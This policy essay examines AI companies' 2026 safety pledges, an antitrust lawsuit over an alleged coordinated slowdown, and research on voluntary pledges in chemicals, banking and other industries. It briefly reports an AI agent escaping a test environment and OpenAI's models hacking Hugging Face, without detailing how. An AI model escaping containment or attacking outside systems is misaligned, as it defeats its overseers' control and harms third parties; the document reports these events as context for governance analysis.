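Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July statement, and they have done a little of what it asks for. Each published his company's scores over time, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. This is a small sacrifice, but outsiders can see it. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but it did so because an AI agent had escaped from a test environment, not because of anything its leaders had signed.

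### When a joint promise may be illegal

American law treats a company that slows down alone very differently from companies that agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for industry-wide coordination in an essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company).

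According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the subscribers are suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. That section bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers say they will pay the same price for products that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They want three times their losses, which the law allows, and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

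The subscribers may well lose. They have to prove there was an agreement, and a chief executive who writes that a competitor is right hasn't necessarily agreed to do anything. They also concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product. But they allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July, which would be better evidence of an agreement than social media posts. A judge is due to hold the first conference in the case on 23 December.

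Even a small chance of losing in court could worry a company's lawyers. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year, and a court decides that the slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. The subscribers would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe triple that, $360 million. A company could therefore owe far more for keeping a joint safety promise than the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53 for breaking its own.

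The legal risk depends on the kind of statement. The First Amendment generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, so the July statement is fairly safe. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers don't object to such requests or to companies slowing down individually. The riskiest statement is "we will slow down if you will", which would commit leaders to more than asking for a law does and would best answer the companies' usual reason for not slowing down.

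The lawsuit may explain why the latest proposals have companies act individually. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which labs would "individually" adopt common limits. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay as the company's own decision, hours before Altman and Brockman published their post (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Neither company has said that the lawsuit influenced its wording. A court could still infer an agreement if several companies adopted the same limit after discussing it.

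Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver" for safety talks, while Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The head of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The Trump administration later called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

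Suspicion of an antitrust exemption for AI companies is reasonable, because industries have used safety as an excuse to limit competition before. But the companies may not need one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption and preferred guidance from regulators, who can review a plan in advance and say whether they would challenge it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies have more room to work together than the debate over an exemption suggests. If he is right, leaders who blame antitrust law for their failure to agree on limits should at least have asked regulators for such a review.

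### Effects on everyone else

The letters may have influenced politicians more than they influenced the people who signed them. In April 2023 a group of European legislators working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI and called for an international summit. When the extinction statement appeared in May, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it "very carefully". About a week later he announced the first AI safety summit. The second summit, in Seoul, produced the pledge to publish safety frameworks.

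Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before the extinction statement was published, and the success of ChatGPT had given governments a reason to think about AI. The letters probably made the subject more respectable and governments' response somewhat faster. Critics thought the letters also distorted that response. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers criticized the pause letter for focusing on imagined future minds and ignoring the harm companies were already doing to workers and the public.

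The 2026 statements have been less welcome in Washington. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". That same month, however, he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies. California has been more receptive. Governor Newsom's November proposals address the danger that the July signatories had described, AI that speeds up its own development, though the hack of Hugging Face that July probably influenced him more than any letter did.

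## What have pledges achieved in other industries?

Chemical companies, banks and manufacturers have also signed many public pledges. Researchers can study these by comparing measured outcomes, such as pollution, between firms that signed and firms that didn't, across hundreds or thousands of firms. Nobody has all of this data for an AI pledge. In most of the careful studies, signatories improved no faster than other firms on anything expensive, though some took cheap steps. Companies seem to have done better when a regulator could act on their failures, or when keeping the pledge also protected their own property and staff.

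### Chemicals: who joined, and what joining did

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme contained more than 100 management practices. It told firms to keep reducing their waste but didn't say by how much. Firms graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and a decade after the programme began, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

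King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic release figures that plants had to report by law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type.

Members were dirtier than non-members on this measure, but Responsible Care may not have been the cause. Dirty firms had more reason to join, because they had more to learn from other members and membership gave them some protection from activists and regulators. Wang and colleagues suspected the opposite selection effect among AI companies, where the earliest signatories of the White House commitments may already have been the best prepared.

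The table shows four ways of comparing members with non-members, each of which removes more of the selection effect than the one before.

| Comparison | What it allows for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | Plant size and type | Members were dirtier |
| Yearly improvement | Measured differences between firms, such as size and starting emissions | Members improved more slowly |
| Each firm with its own earlier record | Any lasting difference between firms, even an unmeasured one | No significant effect |
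| Plants whose owners had a reason to join that came from elsewhere | Differences that change over time too, if the method's assumptions hold | Members' plants polluted more |

King and Lenox made the first three comparisons. The third is fairer than the second, but it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed firms down, but more confident that it hadn't sped them up.

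Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, made the fourth comparison, which relies on a firm joining with all its plants at once. Suppose regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow may then join Responsible Care, since it already has to do much of what the programme requires. Its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant. If such plants then cleaned up faster than similar plants outside the programme, membership would be the likely cause.

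In the version published in 2013, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found instead that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so a rise that large would cancel nearly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft, which used fewer plants and a different measure, they found no average reduction, and a rise of 7–9% in only some of their calculations.

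The main weakness is the assumption that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership. If Dow responded to the pressure by moving polluting work to Louisiana, for example, membership would look more harmful than it was. All these comparisons could also miss a benefit to the industry as a whole. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and non-members began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards firms outside it, in which case the programme did some good, though not by changing its members.

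Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants over the same years as their pollution study. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Even the lower figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

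The same firms may therefore have become safer under the programme without polluting less. One plausible reason is that companies had their own reasons to use good advice about preventing explosions, which destroy their plants and injure their workers, while people living nearby bear much of the harm from pollution.

### What outside certification added

King and Lenox thought that a programme like this might need "informed outsiders" who could investigate and punish members. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, the programme's defenders replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the industry went part of the way towards King and Lenox's idea by requiring every member to hire accredited outside auditors.

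The audits made no measurable difference. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

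This may be because the auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but had no emissions limit to enforce because the programme didn't set one. Government rules also covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Members and non-members were therefore following many of the same rules, so the audits could add less.

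Certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. Responsible Care modelled its audits on this standard. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which certified plants cut pollution more than other plants. But firms choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on every member, so some of the better result may come from the kind of firm that volunteers for an audit.

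The chemical industry also tried outside advisers. According to Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a personal essay by a critic of self-regulation, the industry abolished Responsible Care's Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and a short-lived successor in 2006. The essay is a weak source, and it doesn't show whether either body influenced anything.

### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched its Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to respect principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and later added corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive. It must report on its own progress each year, but for most of the 2000s it could go four years without reporting before the UN removed it from the list. The Compact's organisers defended the low barrier because they wanted companies with serious problems to join and learn from the others.

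Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this idea on 2,950 large American firms between 2000 and 2010. They used ratings that count a firm's "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A firm can earn a strength cheaply, for instance by starting a recycling programme or adopting a human-rights policy. Concerns such as hazardous waste and labour abuses in the supply chain cost much more to fix.

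Berliner and Prakash found that after firms joined, their ratings for strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations more than other firms' did over the same years, and their ratings for concerns rose by about 0.7 more. (A standard deviation measures how widely firms' scores are spread.) Members had therefore taken more of the cheap steps while their expensive problems got worse. The pattern held when Berliner and Prakash compared members only with firms of similar size and profits.

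The study's main weakness is that only 42 of the 2,950 firms were members. Joining may also have attracted attention, so that activists and analysts found problems they would otherwise have missed. Berliner and Prakash tried to allow for this, but their method couldn't also remove lasting differences between firms. It is safer to conclude that joining didn't lead companies to fix expensive problems than that it caused new ones.

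### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. The statement committed them to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, but it set no targets.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reviewed more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which promised to serve all stakeholders. Within two years, 105 of these companies had updated their corporate governance guidelines, but only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and still mentioned only shareholders'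 long-term interests. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals to carry out the statement, and all 26 companies opposed them. Most said that signing hadn't required them to change anything.

This is strong evidence about what the companies thought they had promised, but weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company could treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. Bebchuk and Tallarita also didn't compare the signers with companies that hadn't signed.

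In *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) compared signatories with other companies. In 2019, signatories already had better ratings for human rights, emissions, and their treatment of employees and communities. Their ratings for employees and communities then improved further. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

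Dammann and Lawrence argue that investors could learn from the statement which executives cared about these things, not that it created new duties. An executive who doesn't care is more likely to contradict the statement later, and so has more to lose by signing. On this argument, a pledge could help customers and employees pick out the better companies even if it didn't change what any company does.

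A signed pledge is a sign of good conduct only if the better companies are the ones that sign. In Responsible Care the dirtier firms joined, and firms that joined the Global Compact already had more serious problems than those that didn't, so a signature on either pledge would have been misleading. Neither pledge had strong checks, which may be why firms with poor records felt safe signing.

### Climate promises by banks and other companies

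Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance pledged to set interim targets and to bring their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050, according to MIT Sloan. A bank could do this by lending less to polluters or by persuading its borrowers to pollute less.

Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used official records of European bank loans to test whether banks that made climate pledges changed their lending or influenced their borrowers. These banks did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any more than other banks did, and they did not lend more to renewable-energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. The researchers say their estimates rule out even moderate effects, which is stronger evidence than not detecting an effect.

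Making the commitment did improve a bank's rating for environmental and social conduct, according to an earlier version of the research (Sastry, 2024). The largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were more likely to commit. The study's main limit is that it covers only the first years of a commitment that runs to 2050.

*Walking the Talk?* (2025) gives a more favourable picture, based on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than other banks, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. But the banks' own managers reported those practices, and the banks that signed may already have been greener. Pledges may matter more where regulators require less of banks, though the surveys can't show that.

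Promises about a company's own emissions are easier to check, at least when they have a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in Nature Climate Change, examined 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 61% met their targets and 9% missed them. The other 31% stopped reporting on their targets, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met them. The study had no comparison group, and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020, so some may have met their targets by luck.

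Companies that missed their targets suffered almost no consequences. The media reported on only three of the 88 failures, and the companies' share prices and environmental ratings did not fall noticeably. But companies had received better press and higher ratings when they announced the targets. The earlier reasoning about reputation implies that a company has little reason to keep a promise if it gains from announcing it and loses nothing by breaking it. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research resembles the targets that disappeared, except that departing staff drew attention to it.

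### When inspection or a threat of law helped

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the government that they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they had often broken the law before. Regulators choose where to inspect, so the closely watched plants may have differed in other ways.

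The finding about threats complicates the common view that pledges work when governments pressure companies. A company that signs to avoid an immediate penalty may lose interest in its pledge once the threat passes, while regular inspections give it a continuing reason to comply. The White House put political pressure on AI companies in 2023 but arranged no inspections afterwards.

Nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry policing itself with a regulator behind it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Twice the institute passed its own assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", and in one case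 the regulator ordered a shutdown. However, Rees had no comparison group, since almost every operator belonged to the institute, and government rules were changing at the same time.

A government can also reward companies for proving that they comply. Vidovic and Khanna describe a Mexican programme in which a company certified as "clean" can delay inspections and possible fines. This gives companies a reason to take part, but some may join more for the delay than to improve.

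In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King later listed three features that successful programmes share. Campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, someone impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The studies support the need for pressure better than the need for impartial checks. Responsible Care added outside checks without any visible benefit, probably because its auditors examined management systems rather than emissions. Impartial checks are likely to help only if they cover the result that matters and someone can act when a member fails them.

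The third condition also carries a risk when applied to AI companies. Programmes need to change as their members learn, but a company that can revise its promise alone may do so to escape it. Chemical firms at least had to agree changes with the rest of their association.

### Does a written code change what individuals do?

Pledges are also meant to influence the people who build products. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The researchers gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work, and told only some participants to consider the code when answering. The code had no observed effect on their decisions.

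Van Maanen cites this controlled experiment against lists of principles. The researchers decided who would see the code, so a selection effect can't explain the result. The experiment's main weakness is that the choices were hypothetical. Nobody risked a deadline or a job, and people who choose well in a hypothetical case may still need the support of a written code when a manager is pressing them to ship. The participants also hadn't promised anything, and someone who publicly signs a pledge not to build weapons has more at stake than someone who has just read a list of principles.

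The experiment is therefore good evidence that just handing developers a document achieves little. It didn't test a code that managers enforce, or one that employees can cite when they refuse an order, as Google's staff cited the company's AI principles when they objected to its military work.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The number of companies is the most obvious difference. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has six signatories, and a rough calculation shows what that does to a study. Berliner and Prakash's estimate for costly problems was 0.71 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.34 either way. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of members, so with six members instead of 42 it would be:

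0.34 × √(42 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.90.

An effect of 0.71 would then be indistinguishable from no effect. There are also hardly any other companies to compare the signatories with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at once, which makes the programme's effect hard to identify. The White House commitments had the same problem.

A small group may find it easier to keep a promise, though, because members can watch one another and each has a lot to lose from a disaster. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that failures of self-regulation often hurt the whole industry. For example, California's proposals for stricter rules after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face would also apply to OpenAI's competitors. Nuclear operators were a small group too, but regulation limited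 competition between them, whereas AI companies abandon promises mainly when they fear falling behind.

AI also changes faster than the industries in these studies. King and Lenox needed ten years of data on plants that made much the same chemicals throughout. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework in less than three years, and its models changed even more. A ten-year study of the first version would mostly cover years after it had been replaced.

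Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome in comparing these industries with AI. American law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases every year, yet economists still disagreed about the effect of a government programme that asked firms to halve their releases of 17 chemicals. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes two conflicting studies. One attributed large reductions to the programme, and the other found no effect after allowing for changes over time.

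AI companies have no equivalent duty to report a common measure of harm or risk. Researchers could count some outcomes, such as security breaches or models released without test results. But if a catastrophe has never happened, counting can't show whether a pledge has reduced the risk of one, even if the reduction was large.
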